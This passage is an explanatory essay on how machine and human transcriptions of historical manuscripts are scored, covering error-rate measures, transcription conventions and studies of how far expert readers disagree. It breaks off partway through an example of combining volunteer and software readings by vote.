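# Evaluating machine transcription of historical manuscripts when experts themselves disagree

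## How old handwriting is transcribed and how transcriptions are scored

Transcription means copying a handwritten document into typed text. Archives hold many letters, court records, wills, account books and registers that few people can now read easily, because letter shapes have changed, spelling was not standardized, and ink has faded. With a typed copy, a historian can search thousands of pages for one surname, and an editor can publish a letter that only specialists could otherwise read. Economic historians also turn transcriptions into data, as *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) does with German patents from 1877 to 1918.

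Until recently, people did nearly all transcription of old handwriting. Handwritten text recognition (HTR) software, which turns an image of handwriting into machine-readable text, now does much of it, and on some material it makes about as few errors as trained people do. These error counts come from comparing the software's text with a human transcription of the same page, so they are only as reliable as that transcription and the rules of the comparison.

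Human transcribers differ widely in training. Palaeographers, who specialise in old handwriting, take on the hardest scripts, and archivists transcribe parts of the collections they look after. Scholarly editors work slowly and in teams. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) describes the routine of a project that publishes the letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. A student intern or an editor types the text and proofreads it, each editor who did not type it proofreads it again, and the director settles any remaining doubts. At least two people go over every manuscript, at least four times in all.

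Other institutions rely on large groups of people. The Folger Shakespeare Library in Washington collected transcriptions of its sixteenth- and seventeenth-century manuscripts from palaeography students, interns, staff and online volunteers, then vetted them. The US National Archives had recruited thousands of volunteers by early 2025. A historian working alone usually hires students or, less often, pays a commercial service. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that students transcribe five to seven pages a day and that commercial services charge $6 to $12 a page. The services guarantee 99% accuracy, but only for clear images of clear handwriting, which archives often cannot supply.

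### Two kinds of machine reader

A specialised recogniser learns from images of single lines of handwriting, each paired with its transcription. *Automatic Handwriting Recognition in Historical Documents* (Fischer, 2021) describes a typical older design. Software cuts the page into lines, straightens them and evens out the size of the letters. A narrow window then moves along each line, and at every step a neural network estimates the probability of each character and of "no character". A search procedure uses these estimates to find the most probable text. Nobody has to mark where each letter begins and ends in the training examples, which saves a great deal of labour. Transkribus, a platform owned by a cooperative of universities, archives and libraries, made recognisers of this kind available to people who cannot program. According to *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), eScriptorium extended the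 approach to non-Latin and bidirectional writing. Users can start from a ready-trained model or train their own. Transkribus' user guide *Character Error Rate (CER)* recommends 15 to 30 pages of accurate transcription for a single writer's hand. Accuracy drops when the handwriting looks unlike anything in the training examples.

Vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are general AI models that take images and text as input and write text. The user sends a photograph of a page with an instruction. In 2024, for example, Humphries and Leddy's team asked for the text exactly as it appears, including spelling errors and line breaks. The user does not have to cut the page into lines or train the model on the writer's hand. The model produces its transcription one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the image, the instruction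 and the text already produced. Its skill comes mostly from pre-training on enormous quantities of text and images, very little of which was prepared for reading manuscripts.

Both kinds of system make some use of how likely a piece of text is. One version of Fischer's system keeps this separate from the evidence in the image. It looks for the word sequence *w* that maximises p(*x* | *w*) × p(*w*), where *x* stands for the measurements taken from the image. The first term is high when the words fit the ink. The second is high when the words commonly occur together in the sample texts, and an engineer can adjust its weight. A vision-language model has no separate weight to adjust. A single network, trained largely to continue text, gives one probability for the next token, so it can produce the more usual wording where the ink is faint or the spelling odd. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues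 (2026) also point out in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* that dedicated recognisers are penalised in training for every wrong character, whereas the generative training of vision-language models tolerates small mismatches with the image if the meaning stays plausible.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect in printed text. The researchers scrambled the letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text, made clean images of the result, and asked each system to reproduce exactly what the image showed. Compared with unscrambled text, the share of wrong characters rose by about 2.5 to 6 percentage points for two traditional recognisers and by roughly 11 to 42 points for five vision-language models. Scrambling the order of whole words made little difference to either kind. The pattern is consistent with the models replacing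 what is on the page with likelier text, though the researchers acknowledge that the models may simply handle unfamiliar strings of letters badly. Parish registers are full of surnames, sums and private spellings, which, like scrambled letters, are hard to guess.

In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries (2025) classed 61% of Gemini 3's errors as changes towards more probable wording, mostly standardised spelling, capitals and punctuation. Errors in names and numbers made up another 6%. A model cannot use its knowledge of English to work out whether a writer put 1765 or 1766, though the surrounding dates can help if the page comes from a journal whose dates run in sequence.

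This reliance on likely text can also help. Human experts use sense and context to read an unclear word, and Fischer blamed the weakness of older systems partly on their lack of any such understanding. Vesalainen and colleagues found that a vision-language model got 0.6% of characters wrong on eighteenth-century print, compared with 1.05% for a dedicated recogniser, even though the vision-language model was more inclined to regularise spelling.

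### Diplomatic and normalised text

Regularised spelling counts as an error only if the transcription was supposed to keep the original spelling, and human transcribers do not all try to. A diplomatic transcription keeps the writer's spelling, capitals, punctuation and abbreviations as they stand. A normalised one changes them to a standard form. Dickenson, in *Journal-letter from John Dickenson to Mary Hamilton*, told his wife in July 1789 that writing had given him a headache. Part of his sentence looks like this in the two forms:

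- Diplomatic: a Headach wch kept me at home all day
- Normalised: a Headache which kept me at home all day

The contraction "wch" was common, and the University of Cambridge's *English Handwriting 1500-1700* lists it for students beside "yr" for "your". The second line follows the Mary Hamilton Papers' *Editorial policies*, where normalising means expanding abbreviations and updating old spellings but keeping the capital H. Another project might make it lowercase. Driscoll, in *Levels of transcription*, finds it more useful to consider each feature separately than to rely on labels, since an editor can make separate decisions about letter forms, punctuation, capitals, layout, abbreviations and the writer's mistakes.

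Editors use "diplomatic" in different senses. At the Folger, a "diplomatic" text leaves abbreviations as written and a "semi-diplomatic" one expands them. Menota's *Levels of text representation*, a guide for editors of medieval Norse texts, calls the version with expanded abbreviations "diplomatic" and the one that retains them "facsimile". The Folger's stricter sense is more useful for judging machines, because expanding an abbreviation requires the transcriber to make an inference.

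Which form is better depends on the reader. A linguist who studies how people spelled in 1789 needs "Headach". Someone searching a large collection for "headache" will miss Dickenson's letter unless the text is normalised, and the Folger offers modernised versions for this purpose. A machine can therefore read the handwriting correctly and still produce a text that suits only one of these readers.

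### Counting errors

The usual measure of a transcription is the character error rate (CER). A program lines up the machine's output with a reference transcription, the human-made text that serves as the standard, and finds the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted characters, D the number the output leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of characters in the reference, including spaces. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. Because N comes from the reference, a model that gets stuck repeating a phrase can have an error rate above 100%.

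Suppose the reference for a line in an account book is "paid 1766 to Jno Smith", which has 22 characters and 5 words. "Jno" is an old abbreviation of John. Three possible outputs score as follows.

| Output | Changes | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid 1765 to Jno Smith | 1 substitution | 1/22 = 4.5% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Paid 1766 to Jno Smith | 1 substitution | 1/22 = 4.5% | 1/5 = 20% |
| paid 1766 to John Smith | 1 omission, 2 additions | 3/22 = 13.6% | 1/5 = 20% |

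The first output puts the payment in the wrong year. The second gets the same score, though it has a capital letter that few historians would care about. The third gives the right year and the right man, but its CER is three times as high. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both measures for treating all errors alike, whatever their effect on meaning. The Taylor and Fillmore editors found a real case in which Gemini got two characters wrong in a whole letter, turning "Vetos" into "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

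WER is normally higher than the character error rate because one wrong character makes the whole word count as an error. In *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, Chagué (2025) wrote a sentence with an error in about every second word and found that almost 91% of its characters were still correct. Most people could read it easily. Chagué also noticed that Transkribus had transcribed a "B" in the margin as a Cyrillic letter that looks almost the same. A person checking the page would probably miss the substitution, but the scoring program counts it as an error.

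Some evaluators change the scoring rules to try to better reflect the errors that matter. Humphries and colleagues scored every transcription twice. Their strict score counted any difference from the reference, while their modified score ignored capitals and punctuation and did not penalize a model for correcting a misspelled word. Both counted wrong digits, so under the modified rule "1765" is still an error but "Paid" is not. Most historians would want this, but an editor preparing a diplomatic text would not. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of model. In the 2025 test, Gemini 3 Pro's WER was 4.42% on the strict count and 1.33% on the modified count after Humphries also excluded ambiguous and illegible text, which required someone to judge which text was ambiguous.

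A model's score also depends on whether page error rates are summarized by their mean or their median. On 175 mostly typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship, Gardella and colleagues found a median CER of 1.72% for the model Qwen 3.6 and a mean of 11.17%. Reporting only the median would make the model look safe to run unattended, and reporting only the mean would make it look too inaccurate to use, because most pages had almost no errors and a few had very many.

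Rules of thumb for acceptable error rates deserve some suspicion for the same reasons. Transkribus advises that a CER under 2% suits scholarly editions with minimal review, that 2 to 5% suits most research, and that even 10 to 15% is good enough for keyword searches. The fifty English pages that Humphries and Leddy use for testing average about 200 words each, or over a thousand characters. At 2%, such a page has around twenty wrong characters, and the percentage doesn't show whether the errors are in commas or dates.

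### The reference is also a reading

All of these figures are calculated as if the reference transcription were correct. Computer scientists call it ground truth, a name that suggests something measured directly. Romein, Hodel and colleagues, in *Exploring Data Provenance in Handwritten Text Recognition Infrastructure*, trace the idea to the belief that one can describe an object as it is, which they call "highly problematic". They write that in practice, ground truth is a text that follows stated standards and that at least some group of people considers accurate.

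The way people make the reference affects what it contains. Some projects adapt an existing edition and inherit its conventions, which may be hard to identify afterwards. Others correct a machine's draft. Humphries and colleagues proofread output from Transkribus, one of the systems in their test. Chagué took some help from Gemini's reading of a letter by the mathematician George Boole when checking how well Transkribus had transcribed it. Correcting a draft saves hours of typing, but the corrector can miss a plausible mistake.

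*ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful procedure to build a set of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. Two transcribers who knew such manuscripts well followed a written guide, and a philologist supervised them. They first trained by independently transcribing the same kind of material. None of the six earlier Arabic datasets surveyed in the paper includes a measure of how far its transcribers agreed. The project left out one manuscript because 57% of its lines contained illegible text. This was sensible for a training set, but it means that scores on the remaining pages are weak evidence of how well a model reads the pages people find hardest.

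The score also depends on the conventions used in the reference transcription. Humphries and colleagues omitted crossed-out words from their reference, so any that a model transcribed would count as errors. The Taylor and Fillmore editors record both a word and the word written over it, so the same output would be closer to correct by their standard.

Some decisions have no firm basis. The Mary Hamilton Papers editors tell capitals from small letters by comparing letter forms within a writer's hand, but they admit that "some arbitrariness is inevitable". The capital in "Paid" could be such a case, and the 4.5% would then reflect an arbitrary choice by whoever typed the reference. The year may be uncertain too. If its last digit is so cramped that one archivist reads a 6 and another reads a 5, the output "1765" is either an error or a perfect transcription, depending on which of them made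 the reference.

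## Why competent readers transcribe the same page differently

Two careful, well-trained archivists can read the last digit of a year differently. Transcriptions of the same page differ for five main reasons: one reader made a slip, the readers followed different conventions, the marks fit more than one letter, damage forced the readers to guess, or one reader knew something the other didn't.

Some transcripts differ even when their editors agree about what is on the page. Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt, in *Interpreting Difference among Transcripts*, compare two printed versions of a phrase from Thomas Jefferson's draft of the Declaration of Independence: "the laws of nature & of nature's god" and "the laws of nature and of nature's God". The versions differ by four character changes because one editor modernised the text, not because the editors disagree about what Jefferson wrote.

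*What is Transcription? (Part 2)*, by Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux, gives a test for telling the two situations apart. For each transcription, an evaluator lists every statement about the manuscript that follows from it under its transcriber's rules. If the two lists are identical, the transcriptions agree. If one list contains all of the other, its transcription is more detailed. Otherwise, the evaluator combines the lists and looks for a contradiction. The transcribers disagree only if there is one, and the contradiction shows where they disagree. The first Jefferson version implies that the word is "and" and that he wrote it as "&", while the second implies only that the word is "and". Those statements are compatible, but "the last digit is 5" and "the last digit is 6" contradict each other. The test works only if the transcribers' rules are known.

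### Slips

A slip is a mistake that the transcriber would correct on a second look. Brumfield (2021), in *What's the Difference Between a Crowdsourcing Volunteer and a Medieval Scribe?*, found many in the work of volunteers indexing death certificates for the Missouri State Archives. "Bryant" became "Brtabt" and "Melvin Jewel" became "Nekvub Hewek" because the typist's right hand was one key too far to the left. Other volunteers typed the correct text into the wrong box because they missed the tab key or hit it twice.

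Brumfield compares these errors with those of medieval scribes, which the editor Eugène Vinaver sorted in 1939 by stage of copying. A scribe reads the original, turns to the copy with the words in mind, writes them down and then has to find the place again in the original. A touch-typist hardly looks away from the image and so should lose the place less often, but may never look at the typed text.

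Transcribers make fewer slips when they take more care, but their attention is limited. Robinson and Solopova (1993), in *Guidelines for Transcription of the Manuscripts of the Wife of Bath's Prologue*, set out the rules for the Canterbury Tales Project, which is transcribing the surviving copies of Chaucer's poem. They first tried to record different shapes of the same letter, such as short and round r. This took no extra time, but the transcribers concentrated so hard on the shapes that they missed gross errors elsewhere. Guéville and Wrisley, in *Transcribing medieval manuscripts for machine learning*, think this trade-off has changed, because software can now produce a first draft and leave people free to concentrate on small features. Gross errors may still get through, because correctors easily miss plausible ones.

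A second transcriber is probably a better safeguard, since two people seldom make the same typing error in the same place. For an edition of Codex H, an early New Testament manuscript, *Transcription Guidelines* (Allen, 2023) plans two independent transcriptions, which a third person will reconcile.

### Different conventions

Under the American Philosophical Society's *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines*, transcribers should copy exactly what is on the page, including misspellings and abbreviations. Under Ad fontes' *Transcription Guidelines*, from the University of Zurich, they should spell out unambiguous abbreviations and use modern punctuation. Dickenson's "wch" would stay "wch" under the first set of rules and become "which" under the second.

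Transcribers can avoid most such differences by agreeing on a rule before they start, though some rules work by discarding information. The NTVMR, the University of Münster's online workspace for New Testament manuscripts, has transcribers put every letter in lower case and leave out punctuation. They therefore don't have to decide whether a large letter is a capital, but researchers can't use the transcriptions to study capitals.

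Written rules also have gaps. Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux (2026), in *Transcriptional implicature*, observe that editors usually list their departures from normal practice but rarely describe normal practice, because it seems too obvious to mention. But different groups of scholars find different things obvious. The guidelines of Ex scriptore (2018), an Oxford series of medieval texts, sensibly allow for such gaps by asking transcribers who add a rule to apply it throughout and explain it at the start of the text.

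### Marks that fit more than one letter

Many medieval scribes built i, n, u and m from the same short vertical stroke, called a minim, so two minims can be an n or a u. In the Canterbury Tales manuscripts, words such as "condicion" often end in two minims with a line above them. Either the minims are an n and the line is decoration, or they are a u and the line stands for a missing n, which gives "condicioun".

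Robinson and Solopova settled this with a rule that transcribers should write n where there is no line, and u where there is one, treating the line as an n. They admitted the rule was imperfect but preferred it to having each transcriber decide case by case. The rule makes transcribers consistent, but they could all be wrong about what the scribe meant. Dase and Bitner, who both transcribed for the project, describe a later version that keeps more of the evidence. Where an abbreviation is possible, the transcriber records whether the minims look like u, n or neither. If they look like neither, the transcriber enters two plain strokes so that the reader can see the letter was unclear.

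El Jamiy and colleagues met a similar problem in medieval Arabic manuscripts. Several Arabic letters share a basic shape and differ only in their dots, which some scribes left out. The project's two transcribers produced versions of four test pages that differed in 2.6% of characters. They disagreed over words with missing dots, despite having a written guide, and had trouble with a string of digits that matched no standard set of numerals. El Jamiy's team attributes these disagreements to the manuscripts rather than the transcribers. The examples are convincing, but the paper doesn't show how many of the other differences were ordinary slips.

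Readers can often identify an undotted word from the rest of the sentence, but they can rarely identify an unclear number that way. Another copy of the same treatise may show the number clearly. That is good evidence of what the author wrote, but weaker evidence of what this scribe wrote, because scribes miscopied numbers.

Readers can also disagree about capitals, because in many hands a capital S is just a larger version of the lowercase s. The Mary Hamilton editors compare letters within a hand, but this can still leave a medium-sized letter undecided. More comparisons don't help, because the writer may not have had two distinct letters in mind.

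Experience resolves some ambiguities. *Variability as a Key Factor For Understanding Medieval Scripts* (Stutzmann, 2018) gives examples from thirteenth-century writing in which a non-expert could easily confuse a, d and a joined ct, or take an s for a flattened 8. Palaeographers learn to tell such forms apart, but Stutzmann notes that their methods remain mostly unconscious, which makes it hard for one expert to persuade another.

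### Interchangeable signs in the Paris Bible Project

Abbreviation signs are also difficult because a transcriber has to identify both the sign and the letters it stands for. A p with a line through its tail can mean "per" or "par" in a Chaucer manuscript. If the scribe spelled the same word in full nearby, the transcriber can copy that spelling. Otherwise, according to Dase and Bitner, the transcriber guesses from context, and the project may later change the spelling to the one most common in the Hengwrt manuscript, one of the earliest copies.

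The Paris Bible Project, which Guéville and Wrisley run, avoids this guess by leaving abbreviations as they are. It studies Latin Bibles of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to learn individual scribes' habits, so "respondit" (he answered) stays as "℟ndit" if the scribe wrote it that way. The main rule is to stay as close as possible to what is visible, using the simplest computer character that fits. Transcribers first look through samples of the manuscript to see which signs occur. They don't give every flourish its own character, because very rare forms add little to a statistical comparison. They also avoid distinctions that ordinary software would erase. If someone used a capital D for one of two shapes of d, the difference would disappear when a program converted the text to lower case. When the rules conflict, transcribers choose between them based on the research question.

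Even these rules require interpretation. In one French manuscript, the scribe shortened "bien" to "bie" and drew a line over both the i and the e. The Paris Bible Project's *Transcription Guidelines* place such a line according to the letter it replaces, not its position on the page, and call this decision arbitrary.

The Paris Bible Project's *PBP Correct-a-thon Besançon 2023* describes a harder case, from a team correcting a machine transcription of a thirteenth-century Bible at Yale. The sign ꝫ stands for "ue" or "us", often after a q. It has its usual shape on one page but looks exactly like a semicolon on the next. The team decided that both were the same sign, based on their position in the sentence and the modern text of the Latin Bible. They also found some support in the software's output, which had turned every semicolon into ꝫ. That is weak evidence, because software trained to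 make this change would make it whether or not it was correct.

Using ꝫ in both places also removed a possible clue to who wrote the pages. The team suspected that two scribes had shared them, and the shape of the sign might help to tell the scribes apart. For another sign, a g with a small o above it, the team could not decide between "igitur" and "ergo". Both mean "therefore", so the sense of the passage is little help.

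### Damage filled by inference

Where ink has flaked off or stone has broken away, a reader must either leave a gap or infer what was there. The emperor Augustus had an account of his achievements inscribed in public, and the best surviving copy, on a temple in Ankara, is missing a word in a passage about his position at the end of the civil wars. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen supplied "potitus", meaning that Augustus had taken control of everything, and editors printed this for generations. Thomas Drew-Bear and John Scheid (2005), in *La copie des Res Gestae d'Antioche de Pisidie*, then published evidence from a second copy, in what is now south-western Turkey, that the word was "potens", which means that Augustus was in control but not that he had taken it. Mommsen's guess was good Latin and fitted the gap, so readers could not have found the error by examining the Ankara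 stone more closely.

A rule against guessing prevents this kind of error but does not recover the unreadable words. El Jamiy's transcribers entered a tag wherever they could not recover a word, and only 30 of the 2,969 lines from their main treatise contain any tag. The true amount of damage is higher, because they transcribed any damaged word they could still read. They also had a scholarly edition of one chapter to consult, and someone who already knows what a sentence should contain will probably find more of it legible.

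### What the reader already knows

Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt give an extreme example of how knowledge affects reading. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote parts of his notebooks in a code that replaces each letter with another. Two readers who don't know the code transcribe one coded word as "munonyqi" and "wunouyqi". A reader who knows the code transcribes it as "muuvnyzi", which decodes to the German "offenbar" (evidently). This reader has a reason to look for the same letter in the second and third places, where the others saw a u and an n.

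The key to the code would have helped the first two readers, but more care would not have. Local knowledge can help in the same way. An archivist who knows the families and farms of a parish can compare an unclear signature with a short list of names, while a visitor has to rely on the shapes of the letters.

Readers can share a key or a list of names, but other knowledge is harder to pass on. A manifesto by palaeographers and computer scientists, reprinted in Duntze, Schaßan and Vogeler's *Kodikologie und Paläographie im digitalen Zeitalter 3* (2015), says it is difficult to record how a reader reached a reading, which alternatives they rejected and how much doubt was left. A later reader who disagrees often has only the final reading to argue against.

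Two careful, competent readers of the same image can follow the same rules, share everything they know and still transcribe an undotted word or a worn digit differently. Better working habits cannot remove these contested readings, though new evidence, where it exists, sometimes can.

### Whether a transcription records or interprets

Scholars have long argued about how much of this judgement ordinary transcription involves. In *A System of Manuscript Transcription* (1999), David Vander Meulen and Thomas Tanselle described the task as an effort to report precisely what a manuscript contains, as far as type allows. On this view, a good transcriber keeps interpretation to a minimum.

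Robinson and Solopova had argued that transcription involves interpretation from the start. They described it as translation from the manuscript's system of signs into the computer's, and called the result "fundamentally incomplete and fundamentally interpretative". Since no definitive version was possible, they thought people should judge their transcriptions by how useful they were to others. Elena Pierazzo (2011), in *A Rationale of Digital Documentary Editions*, stressed that transcription also involves selection. A page has an unlimited number of features to record, so even an editor who wants to reproduce the document closely must decide where to stop. Herbert Youtie, who edited Greek papyri, made the point in the title of a 1963 lecture, *The Papyrologist: Artificer of Fact*. Historians treat the printed text of a papyrus as a fact, but an editor had to make it out of damaged marks.

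In *What is Transcription?*, Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen try to define the relation between a manuscript and its transcription more exactly by distinguishing marks, tokens and types. A mark is anything visible on the page, including a stain. It becomes a token when a reader takes it as an instance of a type, such as the letter a. In the simplest case, one document is a transcription of another if readers can find the same sequence of types in both. They deliberately leave how a reader gets from marks to types out of the definition.

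This first version had no way to describe two transcribers who disagree, so Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt later separated three decisions that a transcriber makes:

- Which marks are writing? One transcription of a Roman tombstone from northern Britain has dots between the words of its last line, and another has none.
- Which differences matter? One transcriber of a Spanish poem keeps the long s in "viſta" and another types "vista".
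- Which letter is each mark? The readers of Wittgenstein's code differed over this.

The later model also allows undecided answers. If a mark is certainly an i or a j but nobody can tell which, the transcriber can record it as "i/j".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen accept that a competent reader has to interpret the marks. The important question is whether usefulness can decide between two readings. It can for the long s, because both transcribers agree about the manuscript and want different things from the text. But Wittgenstein wrote one sequence of letters for the coded word, so at most one of the three readings is correct, however useful the others are. Robinson and Solopova must have accepted something like this too, or they could not have complained about gross errors.

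Dase and Bitner's project now records both the letters on the page and how they are interpreted. In one manuscript of the Canterbury Tales, a scribe wrote "sort", which in Middle English could mean fate, and someone later added "une" above the line to make "fortune". Nobody altered the first letter. Long s and f look so similar in this hand that the same strokes can be read as the s in "sort" and the f in "fortune". The project stores three versions, so that a reader who rejects the interpretation can go back to the letters: the letters on the page, the original word and the corrected word.

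### How editors mark doubt

Editors of papyri and inscriptions do something similar with the Leiden conventions, which scholars agreed on in 1931. The conventions use a small set of signs to separate what is visible from what the editor has contributed.

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ạ | Traces of the letter survive, but on their own they could fit another letter |
| [abc] | The letters are lost and the editor has supplied them |
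| [...] | About three letters are lost and the editor has not supplied them |
| (abc) | The editor has expanded an abbreviation |
| ⟨abc⟩ | The editor has added letters that the writer left out |
| {abc} | The writer included these letters by mistake |
| ⟦abc⟧ | The writer deleted these letters |

With these signs, the passage about Augustus appears as "[potitus reru]m om[n]ium", so a reader can see that the editor supplied the whole of "potitus". Without the signs, the passage reads "potitus rerum omnium", and the editor's guess looks as secure as the letters on the stone.

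A plain text file can store brackets and even dotted letters, but people often remove them to make the text easier to search or process. Guéville and Wrisley warn that software may split a word at a bracket, and that plain text cannot hold the italics many editors use to mark expanded abbreviations. El Jamiy's team removed special characters before comparing its two transcribers. Ad fontes asks transcribers to put doubts about a reading in the critical notes, which are lost if someone copies only the main text. A program that scores a machine's transcription against text without these marks and notes will treat the editor's guesses as certain.

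Readers also need a key to know what the signs mean. Sperberg-McQueen and Huitfeldt had to invent an example of two identical transcriptions with contradictory meanings, but square brackets are close to a real one. Under the Leiden conventions they enclose text that is no longer there, while the American Philosophical Society uses them for crossed-out text that is still easy to read.

### Two accepted readings that were wrong

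Editors can also be wrong about readings they had little doubt about. In 1914 a Roman writing tablet was found at Tolsum, in the north of the Netherlands. People wrote on such tablets by scratching a layer of wax with a metal point. The wax is now gone, leaving only the scratches that reached the wood, among the grain and later damage. The classicist Carl Wilhelm Vollgraff published the tablet in 1917 as a contract for the sale of an ox in the reign of Trajan, which began in AD 98. Historians of Roman law and trade cited the contract for most of a century.

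Alan Bowman, Roger Tomlin and Klaas Worp (2009), in *Emptio Bovis Frisica*, reread the tablet using new digital images. Photographs lit from different angles brought out the scratches, and image processing helped separate them from the wood grain. The tablet records a debt, not the sale of an ox, and dates from AD 29, about seventy years or more before the supposed sale. Bowman and Tomlin also had long experience of Roman handwriting from Britain, much of which archaeologists had not yet found in Vollgraff's time.

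The second case dates from 1904, when Edward Nicholson, the head of Oxford's Bodleian Library, published a small lead tablet from Bath. He read it as a fourth-century letter from a man called Vinisius to a woman called Nigra, warning her about a follower of the heretic Arius. Such a letter would have been remarkable evidence of Christianity in Roman Britain. Tomlin (1994) showed in *Vinisius to Nigra* that Nicholson had been reading the tablet upside down. Finding the error required no new imaging technique.

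By then Tomlin had edited well over a hundred lead tablets excavated at Bath in 1979 and 1980, many of them requests for the goddess Sulis to punish thieves. This work helped him recognise the handwriting and the kind of text on Nicholson's tablet, and he saw that it was another curse. Nicholson had read the tablet upside down and still found names, grammar and a religious dispute in it, so a reading can make good sense and be entirely wrong.

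## How far human transcribers disagree when measured

To measure how far readers disagree, a project has two people transcribe the same page independently and calculates the CER between their texts, treating one as the reference. The choice of reference hardly matters, because turning either text into the other takes the same number of changes and only the length N differs slightly. The result doesn't show which reader was right, and a mistake that both made counts as agreement.

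Many institutions already collect transcriptions they could use to measure disagreement. At the genealogy organisation FamilySearch, two people separately type the names and dates from every image into an index. According to FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories*, they differ somewhere in most batches, and a third person then chooses between them. Because a batch can hold many entries, this can happen even when indexers rarely disagree about any one entry. If they disagreed about 1% of entries and each batch had 100, about 63% of batches would contain a disagreement. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) had two people transcribe a page from an 1887 directory of Paris doctors, then used the version they agreed on as its standard, which no longer shows where they differed.

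Published figures are scarce. When Humphries and colleagues looked in 2024 for human error rates on historical documents, they found one study. It compared amateurs with archivists on Venetian records, so it doesn't measure how far experts disagree with each other. Figures for two experts reading the same archival hand in the Latin alphabet are especially hard to find, and the clearest expert figure comes from Arabic.

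### Two specialists reading medieval Arabic

The two specialists behind ATHAAR's 2.6% figure are native Arabic speakers who co-wrote the paper. Under their transcription guide, they had to copy exactly what the scribe wrote and add no vowel signs. Each began with eight practice pages. The supervising philologist corrected these and let them continue only when both had understood the guide.

Each reader transcribed the same four pages, one from each of four manuscripts. El Jamiy and colleagues then collapsed repeated spaces, removed special characters and compared the results page by page.

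| Manuscript | Script | Lines | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1166 | Naskh | 33 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Berlin, 1834 | Nasta'liq | 27 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| London, 1174 | Naskh | 31 | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| Paris, 1108 | Naskh | 36 | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| All four | | 127 | 2.6% | 11.7% |

Based on the average line lengths in these manuscripts, the four pages contain roughly 2,400 words and 12,000 characters, so the readers differed over about 280 words and 300 characters, or about one character per differing word. This fits the readers' disagreements over missing dots, but it would also fit disagreements about where one word ends and the next begins.

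On the London page, the readers disagreed on one word in five. The type of script doesn't explain this, because three of the manuscripts, including the one with the least disagreement, are written in the same rounded book hand, Naskh. El Jamiy's team points to the individual scribe and the condition of the page. But with only one page per manuscript, a single difficult passage could account for much of the difference between manuscripts.

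The readers' trouble with unusual digits matters more than its small effect on these rates would imply. The pages come from a chapter on the distances and sizes of the heavenly bodies, and each copy contains about fifty numbers. Under the guide, the readers were to transcribe any number they could read and otherwise insert a tag naming the type of numeral. But digits make up less than 2% of the characters in these copies. If the readers had disagreed about every tenth digit, the CER would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, so one can't tell from a CER of 2.6% whether two specialists would transcribe the same distance to the Moon.

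El Jamiy and colleagues conclude that the images are "largely unambiguous", but their choice of pages makes this less certain. They picked four pages of continuous text, without tables or diagrams, each the first page of the same chapter in a different copy. The practice pages came from six more copies of that chapter, and the readers had a scholarly edition of it. By the fourth page, both readers must have had a good idea of what the passage should say. Two specialists reading an unfamiliar text would probably disagree more often. Familiarity may also have led both readers to the same wrong reading, which comparing their transcriptions would not reveal.

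The team gives 2.6% only as a comparison for its own dataset, on which the best model had a CER of at least 16%. The figure is reasonable for two well-prepared colleagues transcribing legible pages, but there is little reason to expect it for English parish registers, or even for the tables in the same Arabic treatise.

### Volunteers and the Belfort registers

*Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (Tarride, Faine and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample, from readers mostly not chosen for expertise. The town archives of Belfort, in eastern France, wanted to make 18,500 pages of council minutes from 1790 to 1946 searchable. Anyone could help transcribe a sample of them, and 87 people did. Their instructions, nearly the opposite of ATHAAR's, were to correct spelling, restore punctuation and capitals, expand abbreviations, and leave a whole line blank if several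 of its words were illegible.

The volunteers transcribed 24,105 lines, and two people independently transcribed 37% of them. Two people worked on 64% of the pages, but at least one of them often skipped a difficult line or left it blank. Any measure of agreement therefore leaves out many of the lines that people found hardest.

The paper gives no average CER between volunteers, but the team's sorting of the lines shows roughly how often the volunteers agreed. Of about 8,900 lines with two human versions, 32% (2,830) matched exactly, 25% (2,262) differed by less than 5%, and 43% differed by 5% or more. Two differing characters in a 40-character line make a 5% difference, so many lines in the last group may still have been easy to understand.

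Difficult handwriting was only one cause of low agreement. Some images were poor, and the software that divided pages into lines sometimes merged two lines into one. Volunteers also broke the rules by leaving lines incomplete, getting punctuation or capitals wrong, or typing question marks for words they couldn't read. Better images or reminders of the rules would remove some of these differences, but the paper doesn't show how many would remain.

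### Combining versions by vote

Tarride and colleagues combined the versions of a line using ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), a method from speech recognition. The program lines up the transcriptions character by character, leaving a gap where one lacks a character that another has. It then keeps the most common character at each position, or nothing if most versions have a gap there. Two people who disagree produce a tie, so the researchers added transcriptions from two recognisers, DAN and PyLaia, which they had trained on an earlier version of the same dataset.

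The end of one line, about laws on the public measuring of casks, came out like this:

| Reader | Reading |
|---|---|
| First volunteer | des 7 brumaires au 9 |
| Second volunteer | du 7 Brumaire an 9 |
| DAN | des77 Brumaire an 9 |
| PyLaia | des brumaire au 9 |
| Answer the paper gives as correct | des 7 Brumaire au 9 |

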